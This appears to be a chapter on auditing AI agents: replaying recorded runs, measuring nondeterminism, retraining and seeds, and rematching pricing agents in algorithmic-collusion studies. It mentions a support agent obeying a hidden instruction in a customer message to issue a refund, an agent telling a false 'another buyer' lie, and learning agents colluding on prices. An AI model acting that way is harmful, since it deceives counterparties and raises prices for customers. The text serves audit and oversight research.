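Once the auditor has the agent and its records, the next job is to bring it to the chosen moment with its history intact. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system for this called SymTrace, which they use to debug groups of language-model agents. While the agents work, SymTrace records every call to a model or a tool, the reply, and the order of events. A selective replay then goes as follows:

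1. Start the original program again with the same task, starting state and settings.
2. When the program calls a model or tool, intercept the call and compare its position and content with the next entry in the record.
3. If they match, return the recorded reply without contacting the model or tool.
4. If they don't match, stop. Do not look further down the record for an entry that fits.
5. At the chosen call, make the change under test and let the model and tools answer live from then on.

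Everything before the chosen call is replay, and everything after it is resampling.

Suppose the bookseller uses a language-model agent that looks up its stock, reads the rival's price and requests a price from the model. On replay, the agent receives the recorded stock of 40 copies and the recorded rival price of 12.00. Its request to the model should contain both numbers and the original date, 10 March. If it contains today's date instead, the replay stops, because the recorded reply was to a different request. The auditor then knows that an input is missing from the records, in this case the date, which the program took from the computer's clock.

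The method works only if the code and settings are the same, the program's own steps are deterministic, and the record includes every outside input that affected it. Even then, returning a recorded reply doesn't reproduce the original call's effects. If the recorded reply is "price updated", the agent receives that message, but the simulated shop's website still has the old price. The auditor has to restore the website separately before letting the agent run live, usually with simulated tools, which introduce their own errors.

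Luan and colleagues tested selective replay on 536 failed runs by three agent systems doing web tasks. Selective replay reproduced the original failure 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for restarting each task from the beginning. The replayed part was exact in every case, so most of the remaining difference arose after the agents went live. In one case, a request to Wikipedia that had originally succeeded returned an error when the agent made it again. The language model that judged whether two failures were the same also made some mistakes.

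These figures probably understate the benefit of replay for long episodes. In 71 per cent of cases, the replay covered only two or three steps, and in those cases it gained about 10 percentage points over a full restart. When it covered nine or more steps, the gain was about 26 points.

The researchers also took 54 successful runs and restarted each three times from the beginning. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed. So if an auditor restarts a whole episode once and the agent behaves well, that is little evidence that it behaved well in the field.

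### Why the same input gives different output

Luan and colleagues ran everything at temperature zero. At that setting the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical inputs should produce identical text.

Rerunning an agent on the same inputs often doesn't produce the same outputs, because computers round as they add. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Then (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, since rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. An agent's output can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server.

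Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect by running each prompt 50 times on four models. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The variation grew with batch size. With two candidate tokens, the first has probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the second's. If rounding raises d by 0.04, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.51, but one of 0.99 becomes only 0.9904. At temperature zero, this shift can change the choice in the first case but not in the second. An agent's choice is therefore hardest to reproduce when two actions were nearly tied, as could easily happen when it decides whether to undercut or to lie.

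Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. An auditor can make reruns agree with one another by using software that fixes the order of the additions on a given machine. The reruns may still differ from the field run if the company's server didn't use that software, because nobody is likely to have recorded the other requests in the batch.

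In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured where repeated runs of an agent on the same problem first differ. They collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs for each problem and configuration. For one model, the median point of difference was token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For another model, the medians were token 9 and token 32. All of these points come very early in runs that last thousands of tokens.

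In one example at temperature zero, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

### Small differences over 200 steps

If a restored agent has a 99 per cent chance of repeating its recorded action at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of repeating a whole run of 200 steps. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is 82 per cent. The 98 per cent token match that Karvonen and colleagues found is also a rate per step, since they gave the copy the recorded text before each comparison. At that rate, a copy writing a 300-token answer by itself would produce the identical answer about once in 430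 attempts. These figures are only rough guides, because real mismatches aren't independent and cluster where two options are close.

An auditor rarely needs a rerun to match the original word for word, since two differently worded messages can contain the same offer. A more useful measure is the action-match rate, which is found by restoring the recorded history before each step, letting the agent choose once, and counting how often it takes the recorded action. Errors don't accumulate because every step starts from the record. Instead of assuming that replay is exact, Shah (2026) reports such a rate in *Causal Agent Replay*, a tool for finding which step made an agent fail. The paper's one result on fidelity is that a model replays exactly when it runs on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed seed. It gives no figure for models on shared servers, where an auditor would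 most need one.

The steps that fail to match can be as informative as the match rate. Suppose 190 of 200 steps match. If the other ten were near-ties between options, rounding or ordinary sampling may explain the mismatches. If all ten came just after the agent read the rival's price, the auditor has probably restored that input wrongly.

Shah also gives a rule for choosing the restart point. In one of the paper's examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and a support agent obeys it. The agent decides to issue the refund one step before it does so. Restarting from any point before that decision can change the outcome, because the agent makes the decision again. Early, irrelevant steps can therefore look important. To avoid this, Shah picks the latest step at which a new choice still changes the result by more than chance would explain. This rule found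 the right step in an artificial three-step case with a known cause. An auditor could use it to find the point at which a negotiating agent became committed to a false statement.

### Putting the original action back

Suppose the auditor lowers the rival's price in the restored episode, and the bookseller's agent cuts its own price in 8 of 10 continuations. The agent might have cut its price anyway, perhaps because the restart changed something or because it often cuts at that point. To check, the auditor should run another 10 continuations from the same point with the rival's real price. If the agent cuts its price in 3 of them, the estimated effect of the lower rival price is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. If it cuts in 8 again, the estimate is zero.

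Canale and Soulis (2026) call this control a placebo and use it in *ReplayRCA* to measure how well language models can diagnose another agent's mistakes. A worker agent fails while handling refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. A second model reads the run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software rebuilds the shop by repeating every recorded action up to that step, and proceeds only if every reply matches the recorded one byte for byte. The worker then continues from the replacement action five times. For the placebo, the software puts the worker's original action back at the same step, and the worker continues from there five times. The score is the success rate with the replacement action minus the success rate with the original action.

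The researchers used 62 failed runs, selected because the worker rarely recovered when restarted. From the first irreversible action, such as a refund, it succeeded only 3.5 per cent of the time on average. When restarted at randomly chosen steps with its own original action, it succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. Without this placebo for comparison, a worthless diagnosis would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The best model's corrections led to success 55.8 per cent of the time, 51.3 points more than their placebos. The difference between 3.5 and 27.7 per cent suggests that the chance of recovery depends heavily on where the worker restarts, so each correction needs a placebo from the same step.

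A pilot with a stronger worker shows that a few full reruns can mislead. The researchers classed three failures as systematic because the worker had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. But when they restored those runs and put the original action back, the worker succeeded in 60, 80 and 80 per cent of continuations.

When the pricing table is frozen, the placebo also tests the restoration. The program should post its recorded price every time, and if it doesn't, the auditor has restored something incorrectly.

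### How many restarts are enough

Five continuations per condition were enough for Canale and Soulis because they averaged over 62 runs. An auditor with a single episode needs more. Even if an agent does something in all five continuations, its true rate could be as low as 55 per cent, since an agent with that rate would do it five times out of five about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The number of restarts needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose an agent undercuts 30 per cent of the time with the rival's real price and 60 per cent with the changed one. About 42 restarts in each condition give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rates are 30 and 35 per cent, the auditor needs nearly 1,400 in each. Each restart needs a different seed, or the restarts will largely repeat the same draw.

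Rare events need a different calculation. If an event has probability p at each restart, the chance of never seeing it in 300 restarts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.01, so an auditor who never sees the event in 300 restarts can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 1 per cent. When the event never appears, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of restarts.

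That result doesn't show that the recorded event never happened. An agent that makes a false statement in one message out of 1,000 will make about 20 in a month of 20,000 messages, and an investigator will pick one of those 20 to examine. If the rate at that point is also one in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 restarts from it will contain no false statement. If the restored agent closely matches the record on the ordinary steps of the same episode, the absence of false statements is more likely due to their rarity than to a faulty restoration.

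With access to the weights, the auditor can also calculate the probability of a rare message directly. Suppose the agent wrote "another buyer has offered 500" when no such buyer existed. The auditor gives the restored model the recorded text up to that sentence and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token in it. If the product is 0.004, the auditor would otherwise need about 750 restarts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the sentence even once. The probability of the lie is higher than 0.004, because the agent could have told it in other words.

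## Why retraining does not recreate the same agent

Suppose the bookseller's program overwrote its table every night and nobody kept a backup. The authority has the learning program, its settings and perhaps the seed, so it can only retrain.

### Where chance enters

Neural networks normally start training from random weights, while a pricing table may start from zeros or its designer's guesses. The auditor has to know these starting values even when they aren't random. The agent then explores by occasionally posting a random price, and it learns only about the prices it tries. If it happens to try 11.90 on a busy Saturday, it will rate that price more highly than if it had tried it on a wet Tuesday, and will probably post it more often afterwards.

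The order of the updates matters even when the data are the same. Suppose the program sells through two websites and rates the prices 12.50 and 11.90 equally, at 4.00. Both websites charge 12.50 for a day and then report their sales, in an order that could depend on network traffic. One website's sales give a new estimate of 5.00 for that price and the other's give 3.00, and each update moves the rating 15 per cent of the way towards the new estimate. If the 5.00 estimate arrives first, the rating rises to 4.15 and then falls to 3.98, so the program switches to 11.90. If the 3.00 estimate arrives first, the rating falls to 3.85 and then rises to 4.02, so the program stays at 12.50.

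Some training systems have this feature built in. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train teams of agents to control simulated robots and fight video-game battles. Four processes collect experience in parallel, and the learner updates whenever one finishes an episode.

Hardware adds more variation, because the rounding differences that change a language model's output also occur in training, where each one affects the next update. The other bookseller's program may also have been learning from its own starting values and random prices. If so, each price it tried changed the sales from which the first program learned, so repeating the first program's training requires repeating the other's too.

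### Replication failures

Researchers ran into these problems in reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. The problems were worst in deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like those of two different methods (p = 0.0016). The p-value is hard to interpret, because there are 126 ways to make such a split and some will show a difference by luck. But researchers at the time were ranking methods on this kind of evidence. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

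The choice of code also affected the results. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of one training method on the same runner, with networks of the same size, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. An authority that can't get the company's code and uses a public version of the same algorithm might therefore be studying an agent very different from the deployed one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how many runs are needed to compare methods reliably. They trained each of five methods 100 times on 26 Atari games. Most earlier results on this benchmark came from three or five runs, but the median scores were dependable only with 50 to 100.

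They also repeated one method's 100 runs with the same 100 seeds. The two sets of scores were barely correlated, because calculations on the graphics processors weren't exactly repeatable, so the seed alone didn't determine the result. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already begun to examine sources of randomness one at a time, whereas earlier work had measured only the combined effect of changing the seed.

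Most of this research compares training methods, so it focuses on averages. *Let's Play Again* (2019) introduced the term "seeded model" for the single agent that a method produces from particular settings and a particular seed. The authority is investigating a seeded model, which the average over many seeds may describe badly.

### When the same seed gives the same agent

Exact retraining is possible under tight control. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained a simulated drone to hover, five times with one seed and five times with different seeds. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, and they saved the policy every 50,000. The five same-seed policies had identical hashes at every save. None of the policies from different seeds matched, and their final scores varied by about 7 per cent.

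To achieve this, they kept the hardware and all other settings the same and removed the messaging software that usually connects an agent to the robot simulator. That software delivers actions after variable delays, and in a separate test it made repeated flights from the same starting point drift apart.

A company may have recorded a seed that its software never used. Shmueli and Shperberg report that their training program accepted a seed but, in the experiments they describe, used it only to label the runs. It never passed the seed to Python, the numerical libraries, the graphics processor or the simulated environments. Their three runs for each setting were therefore independent, as they point out, but nobody could recreate any of the runs from its seed. An auditor can check for this fault by training twice with the recorded seed and comparing the hashes.

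*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for seeding the main software components and warns that settings meant to make calculations repeatable may not cover every operation. It defines reproducibility as a traceable experiment, measured variation and conclusions that don't depend on one hidden seed. That standard is sensible for research, but an authority trying to recover a particular agent needs an identical run.

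A recorded seed reproduces only the random choices the computer made. If the bookseller trained its program entirely in a simulator and froze it before use, the authority could recreate it with the original code, seed and machine, and check the copy against a hash recorded at the time. But if the program learned from real customers and a real rival, the seed would not reproduce what they did, such as which customers visited the shop in January.

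### Which outcome the learners reach

Chance in training matters most when learning can settle on several different behaviours. In a game called Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both cooperate, a player who plays safe gets 3, and one who cooperates alone gets 0. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 4q on average, which is better than playing safe when q is above 0.75. Two agents that gradually adjust towards whatever earns more will end up always cooperating if both start with a 0.76 probability of cooperating, and always playing safe if both start at 0.74. In either case, neither agent can then gain by changing its behaviour alone.

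Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, started pairs of learners from 441 different points in a Stag Hunt. An ordinary learning rule led to cooperation from 27.0 per cent of the starting points, while a rule that also accounts for how each agent's choices affect what the other learns did so from 42.6 per cent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-price game, the ordinary rule led to cooperation 8 per cent of the time, and rules that account for this influence did so 32 to 37 per cent of the time. An auditor who has the right learning rule but the wrong starting values for either agent could easily get the wrong outcome.

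In the 15-price market, the outcome can vary considerably when only the seeds change. Across the 1,024 pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, the collusion index averaged 0.668 with a standard deviation of 0.184, or about 0.08 in prices. The average is precise, with a standard error of 0.184/√1024, or about 0.006, but that doesn't help an authority explain a single pair, because individual pairs commonly ended 0.18 or more from the average.

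Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn against confusing the standard error, which shrinks towards zero as researchers add runs, with the spread between runs, which stays the same. They trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, using two common methods. Only about a third of the sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve, and some had two peaks. On one task, 30 per cent of the runs by one method failed completely, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean didn't include those failures.

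The same could happen with prices. If 70 pairs of sellers settle at an index of 0.9 and 30 settle at 0, the mean is 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.41. The range within one standard deviation of the mean, 0.22 to 1.04, leaves out all 30 competitive pairs, and no pair is near the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting percentiles, and an auditor should also plot every run's result.

### The price grid

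An auditor who retrains an agent has to build a training market, and choices that look like technical details can change the result more than the seed does. The bookseller's program might choose from 201 prices, running from 11.00 to 13.00 in steps of a penny. To save time, an auditor might let it choose from only 15 prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the effect of this choice with another 1,024 pairs for each number of prices. They kept the lowest and highest prices the same and trained every pair for two million periods. An agent updates one entry in each period, so we can work out how much practice it had.

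| Prices on the list | Entries in each agent's table | Average updates per entry | Mean collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Increasing the number of available prices from 15 to 200 lowered the average price from about 1.76 to 1.58. With 200 prices, an agent could have updated at most a quarter of its entries. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that this sparser experience weakens coordination. Since they held training time fixed, their test doesn't show what agents with 200 prices would do after much longer training.

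The standard deviation across pairs also fell, from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100 or 200. An auditor who retrained with 200 prices would get almost the same index every time and might conclude that they had recreated the agent, even though the original program, with 15 prices, had charged far more. Agreement between retrained agents is evidence about the original only if the auditor has reproduced the original training conditions.

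The same data contain a smaller discrepancy. With 15 prices, the new pairs averaged 0.64, while the original 1,024 pairs averaged 0.668. Chance would normally produce a gap of about 0.007 between groups of that size, so some detail of the training or measurement probably differed as well.

### Paired seeds

Retraining is a good way to compare two designs, even though it is a poor way to recover one agent. Suppose the authority wants to know whether letting the program see its rival's price leads to higher prices. It could retrain the program many times with that input and many times without it, then compare the average prices. If it pairs the seeds, it uses the same set for both versions and takes the difference within each pair of runs.

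If there are n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two versions' results, and ρ is the correlation between results that share a seed. With unrelated seeds, ρ is zero and the last term disappears.

Suppose both versions have a standard deviation of 0.184 and the authority uses 50 seeds. With unrelated seeds, the standard error of the difference is 0.037, so a true difference of 0.05 would be hard to detect. If ρ is 0.9, pairing reduces the standard error to 0.012 and the difference becomes clear. If ρ is zero, pairing leaves the standard error unchanged, and if ρ is −0.5, pairing raises it to 0.045.

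Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, applied the method to a simulated economy of 100 households in which a government learns to set taxes. In one comparison, the government trained 22 times with a universal basic income and 22 times without, using the same seeds. The basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1, with a paired 95 per cent interval of 0.027 to 0.052. When Sharma analysed the same results as if the runs were unrelated, the interval ran from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, so even the direction of the effect would have been uncertain.

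The correlation between paired results was 0.96. Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government towards one of a few tax systems, and that adding the basic income usually adjusts that system without switching it to another. A change that switched many runs to a different system would probably lower the correlation, so pairing may help least when testing changes with the most dramatic effects.

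Pairing runs by seed also works only if the software uses the seed. It would have done nothing in Shmueli and Shperberg's system and helped little in the Atari experiment, where even identical programs with identical seeds had barely correlated scores. Pairing can also fail when the two versions draw random numbers differently. If one version makes an extra draw in each period, every later draw shifts, and the same events no longer get the same random numbers in both runs. Using separate seeds for customers, exploration and starting values reduces this problem.

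The formula also shows that correlation helps little when one standard deviation is much smaller than the other. In the comparison of 15 prices with 200, one is 0.13 and the other less than 0.003, so even a perfect correlation would lower the variance by less than 5 per cent.

### What a population of retrained agents supports

If 430 of 1,000 retrained agents learn to punish price cuts, the authority can say that this design, trained under these conditions, often produces agents that punish them. That finding could support a rule against the design, as Harrington proposes, or a case against a software firm that sold it to many shops. With paired seeds, the authority could also show that a small change to the design would have made punishment rarer.

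The 43 per cent is at best a starting estimate for the bookseller's own program, to be combined with evidence about that agent. One obvious way to do that is to keep only the retrained agents whose prices match the field record. If 80 of the 1,000 match, and 56 of those punish a price cut, the authority has some reason to put the probability that the bookseller's program would punish one at about 70 per cent, provided the simulated training resembled the real training.

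Matching prices is a weak filter, though. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that as exploration fades, the agents visit only a few states near their settled prices. Entries for other states keep their starting values or reflect only a handful of visits. Two agents that post identical prices may therefore respond quite differently to a price cut.

Retraining can support a conclusion about the original agent when the result hardly varies between runs. If none of 300 retrained agents ends at the competitive price, probably fewer than about 1 per cent of such runs would, and the auditor can reasonably infer that the original didn't either. But the choice of price grid can make every run give the same wrong result, so before relying on this inference the auditor should check that the finding holds with other plausible grids, training lengths and rivals.

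### Agents that keep learning

If an agent keeps learning in the field, even a perfect copy contains only its current policy. That policy may have changed a lot since March, and not steadily in one direction.

In one of Shmueli and Shperberg's tasks, two agents jointly controlled a four-legged simulated robot and had to keep a penalty for speeding below 25 per episode. The average penalty over three runs was 0.0 after 100,000 steps, 82.9 after 800,000 and 17.4 after a million. An auditor who tested only the final versions would find the average within the limit and miss that it had earlier been more than three times the limit.

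The company therefore needs to save dated snapshots while the program is in use, and how often it should do so depends on how quickly the policy changes. With the 15 per cent update rule, an entry's old value has a weight of 0.85ⁿ after n updates, or about 10 per cent after 14 updates. A program that sets one price a day and stays in the same state will largely replace the entry for its usual price in two weeks. If it sets a price every minute, the same change takes about 14 minutes.

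A pricing program that stores its replies in a table updates the entry for an off-path state only when the market visits that state. A table saved in April may therefore still contain the program's March replies to price cuts, but the auditor would need to check the log to confirm that the market hadn't visited those states in between. The auditor can't rely on a later copy of a neural network in the same way, because each weight affects many replies, so learning from ordinary days can change how the network responds to a price war.

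The table in the 15-price market has 3,375 entries and takes up about 27 kilobytes, so a company could easily keep a copy from every night. For a large network, the company might save copies less often and log all the data used between saves. The regular hashed saves that Haridevan and colleagues made during training would also work for a deployed program.

A snapshot must include more than the policy's weights. When Haridevan and colleagues tested their saved policies, they also restored the values used to rescale the inputs. Without those values, the same weights would have received different inputs. If the auditor wants the agent to keep learning during the rerun, the snapshot must also contain its exploration rate, random state and any stored experience it learns from. Shmueli and Shperberg's system could store 250,000 steps of experience.

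Whether to leave learning on depends on how long the test lasts. Freezing the agent as it was on 10 March is reasonable for a test of its next few prices. Over a longer period, a frozen agent may keep making a mistake that the real one would have corrected. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that when Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new rivals and left learning on, the agents needed tens of thousands of periods to coordinate again. Ten thousand periods is about 27 years for a program that sets one price a day and about a week for one that sets a price every minute. A rerun with learning on also needs the rival's snapshot from the same date, which the other bookseller may not have kept.

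## Rebuilding the rivals

The authority has now restored the bookseller's program as it stood on 10 March, but it needs a second seller for the program to compete with. Suppose the other bookseller is abroad and doesn't answer the authority's letters. The authority could build a substitute, but the restored program might not behave towards the substitute as it did towards the real rival.

Economists have measured how much the rival matters by rematching agents. They train many pairs, then match each agent with a rival from a different training run. The market and the learning method stay the same, so only the rival changes.

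### Three rematching experiments

Calvano and colleagues were the first of the three teams to try this in the 15-price market. They stopped the agents' random exploration but left learning on, and measured collusion with an index based on profit instead of price. The original pairs had reached 0.85 on this index. With new rivals, it fell at once to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods as the agents updated their tables. The recovery took less than a tenth as long as the original learning.

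Because learning was on, the policies began to change as soon as the new pairs met. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) switched learning off to test the trained policies alone. They used the same kind of market with 20 prices and trained pairs at eight different cost levels. The profit index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 within the original pairs, depending on cost. After rematching, the frozen agents played competitively on average, even after their prices settled. With learning back on, high prices returned, but so slowly that the researchers doubt a real firm could wait for them.

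Eschenbaum and colleagues also gave agents a rival whose costs differed from those of the rival they had trained with. The index fell by 72 per cent on average. The researchers had adjusted demand so that each seller could earn just as much as before, so lower potential profits don't explain the fall.

In the largest and most recent of these experiments, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze their 1,024 pairs and made 2,000 random rematchings. Their price-based collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, as the average price fell from 1.775 to 1.534. In 7.4 per cent of the rematchings, prices ended below the competitive level.

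Every agent also played against nine scripted rivals, which follow simple fixed rules. The agents' index averaged 0.155. It was lowest, at 0.12, against a rival that always charged the competitive price, and highest, at 0.22, against one that always charged the monopoly price of 1.925. An index of 0.22 means an average price of about 1.57, but the best price against that rival is about 1.66, so the agents weren't competing skilfully either.

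The price index of 0.134 and the profit index of 0.20 represent nearly the same result, because profit rises steeply as prices leave the competitive level and flattens out near the monopoly level. If both sellers charge 1.775, the profit index is 0.86, and if both charge 1.534, it is 0.22. Calvano and colleagues found 0.85 and about 0.20, so the two teams agree closely about what happens when trained agents first face an unfamiliar rival.

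### Why the high price depends on the partner

In the two-price game, a high price can depend on which two programs are paired. The rule win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last price if it earned 3 or 4 and changes price if it earned 1 or 2. Suppose the program under investigation and its rival in the field both used this rule and charged the high price every round. If the auditor replaces the rival with tit-for-tat, both programs still charge the high price every round. The table shows what happens with each rival after the program posts one random low price. In each cell, the program's price comes first and the rival's second.

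| Round | With its field rival | With tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, high | low, high |
| 2 | low, low | low, low |
| 3 | high, high | high, low |
| 4 | high, high | low, high |
| 5 | high, high | low, low |

Against the rival it faced in the field, the program returns to the high price in two rounds. If tit-for-tat replaces that rival, the first three rounds repeat forever, and the two sellers never charge the high price together again. An auditor using tit-for-tat would therefore see one stray price permanently end an arrangement that recovered every time this happened in the field.

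Most of a Q-learning agent's 225 replies in the 15-price market have had little training, because its prices and its partner's keep it in a few states. A new rival sets different prices and moves the agent into states where it has had little training, so its replies there are close to arbitrary. Those replies move the rival into unfamiliar states too.

Choosing a substitute that settled at the same price doesn't solve the problem. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched agents whose original pairs had converged to the same price, the index still fell to 0.138, averaged over all 225 starting states. If both agents had settled in pairs where each seller charged 1.777, and the auditor starts them there, both will stay, because each is in the one situation it has learned well and repeats its usual price. From most other starting points, they won't return to that price. So if an auditor picks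 a rival because it matches the field price, starts the market at that price and sees the price hold, the result doesn't show what was holding the price up in the field.

Researchers call this overfitting to a partner, and knew about it before anyone applied the idea to pricing. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports an experiment in which separate pairs of agents learned simple games. On one laser-tag map, an agent lost 34.2 per cent of its reward on average when its partner came from another run with identical settings. Agents had no such loss in two other games, gathering and pathfinding, where they probably didn't need to coordinate. Training each agent against a mixture of policies reduced the loss on the laser-tag map to 5.5 per cent.

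It is less clear how much of the fall comes from losing a particular rival rather than from meeting any stranger. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, trained some agents with one permanent rival and others with rivals that changed at random. In a version with plain Q-learning agents, they then froze both kinds and matched them with strangers. The profit index fell by 0.28 for agents that had kept one rival and by 0.18 for those whose rivals had changed. The difference of 0.10 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.26, so it may be zero. An authority therefore can't treat a fall in price after rematching as proof that the two original agents had learned an arrangement specific to each other.

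### Agents that never see the rival's price

Eschenbaum and colleagues found one kind of agent that kept its high prices after rematching. They retrained their agents so that each took only its own last price as input. At the higher cost levels, these agents reached high prices in training, and the index stayed virtually the same with new rivals.

This result follows almost directly from the design, because a frozen agent that sees only its own last price will post the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does. Arslan and colleagues found the same pattern in their preregistered main experiment. Swapping the partners of frozen agents lowered the profit index by 0.33 when the agents could see their rival's price and by 0.02 when they couldn't.

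Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion. Customers do pay more, but such an agent can't punish a price cut because it can't detect one, so it doesn't meet Harrington's definition of collusion. An auditor who finds that the agent charges high prices against 40 different rivals might take this as strong evidence of a collusive strategy, even though the agent doesn't react to any of them.

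The auditor can check by running the program several times from the same starting point and with the same seed, each time against rivals that price differently. If the program posts the same prices every time, it isn't responding to its rivals' prices. The authority might then ask why the program doesn't use such an obvious input. Eschenbaum and colleagues argue that the real danger may be firms coordinating on the design of their programs before the programs compete.

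### What a substitute rival can prove

An agent can look competitive against substitute rivals even if it colluded with its original ones. In the largest rematching experiment, agents on average set prices two-thirds of the way to the monopoly price with their own partners, but less than a quarter of the way against each of the nine scripted rivals. An authority that tested real sellers like these only against scripts would probably close the case.

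A collusive result against a convenient simulated rival also doesn't show that the agent colluded in the field. The most convenient rival is a copy of the agent itself. Suppose the auditor runs two copies of a frozen pricing table, both starting at 1.777. Each copy's input is its own last price and its rival's, which are equal, so both copies choose the same next price and continue to match in every later period. They can visit only the 15 states in which the two prices are equal, and neither ever undercuts the other. The price may stay high for that reason alone, even if the program would have undercut the real rival on the first day.

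Paired agents can also be too alike without being copies of a trained agent. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that began with identical random policies could reach a profit index above 0.80 with little or no adaptation.

The results from language-model agents can vary just as much with the rival. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Each agent saw its own prices, sales and profits, but not the formula for demand. The baseline agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level with different rivals.

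| Rival or rivals | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Same model, same instructions | 22% |
| Smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Same model, told to maximise short-run profit | 10% |
| Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Frozen Q-learning agent | 2% |
| Two agents like itself | 36% |
| Four agents like itself | 3% |

A company under investigation could choose the frozen Q-learning agent as the rival and report almost competitive prices, while its accuser could choose a copy and report 22 per cent, without either falsifying anything. Some of the difference may come from the rival's own low price bringing down the average, so the auditor should report the tested agent's prices separately.

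The number of sellers matters too. If the bookseller had four competitors with similar agents, a rerun with only one competitor could make collusion look much easier than it was.

### Four ways to supply the rival

The rival's actual program is better than any substitute. If the authority can get both sellers' programs from the same date, it can restore both and start them from a recorded morning. The two companies needn't show each other their code, since the programs only have to exchange prices. If both programs are frozen and always post the price they rate highest, the rerun should reproduce both recorded price paths exactly for as long as the rest of the market matches the record. The auditor can then change one price and see how the two programs respond.

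The original rival often won't be available, because it may have been a person or used a language model that the provider has since withdrawn. When Luo and colleagues tried to replicate an earlier study of language-model pricing, the original models were no longer available, and newer ones with similar prompts didn't collude from most starting points. Freezing the rival can also distort the result if it was learning in the field. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were 8 per cent above the competitive level when the Q-learning rival kept learning and 2 per cent above it when the rival was frozen.

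If the authority has only a record of the rival's prices, it can fit a model to them. The model may predict ordinary days very well, because they make up most of the record. It is weakest off-path, where the authority needs it most. Suppose the two sellers charged the same price every day in March. A model that repeats the rival's own last price fits the record perfectly, and so does one that copies the other seller's last price. If the other seller then cuts its price, the first model keeps its price unchanged and the second matches the cut. Whether the simulated market has a price war therefore depends on which model the auditor's software happens to choose.

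*Bad Habits* (2023) describes how an agent's policy can create correlations in its data that don't hold once the agent acts differently. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment in which agents trained only on other agents' recorded behaviour performed poorly, partly because some combinations of situation and action were rare in the data.

A few price cuts in the record are only weak evidence of how a rival responds. Suppose the restored program cut its price twice in March, and both times the other bookseller followed the next day. A rival that follows only 22 per cent of the time would do that in about one case in 20 (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so two examples are consistent with a wide range of follow rates. If both cuts came in weeks of weak demand, the rival may have been responding to the demand instead. The most useful records come from periods when one of the sellers was still exploring or posted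 a price by mistake, because they show replies to prices outside the usual pattern.

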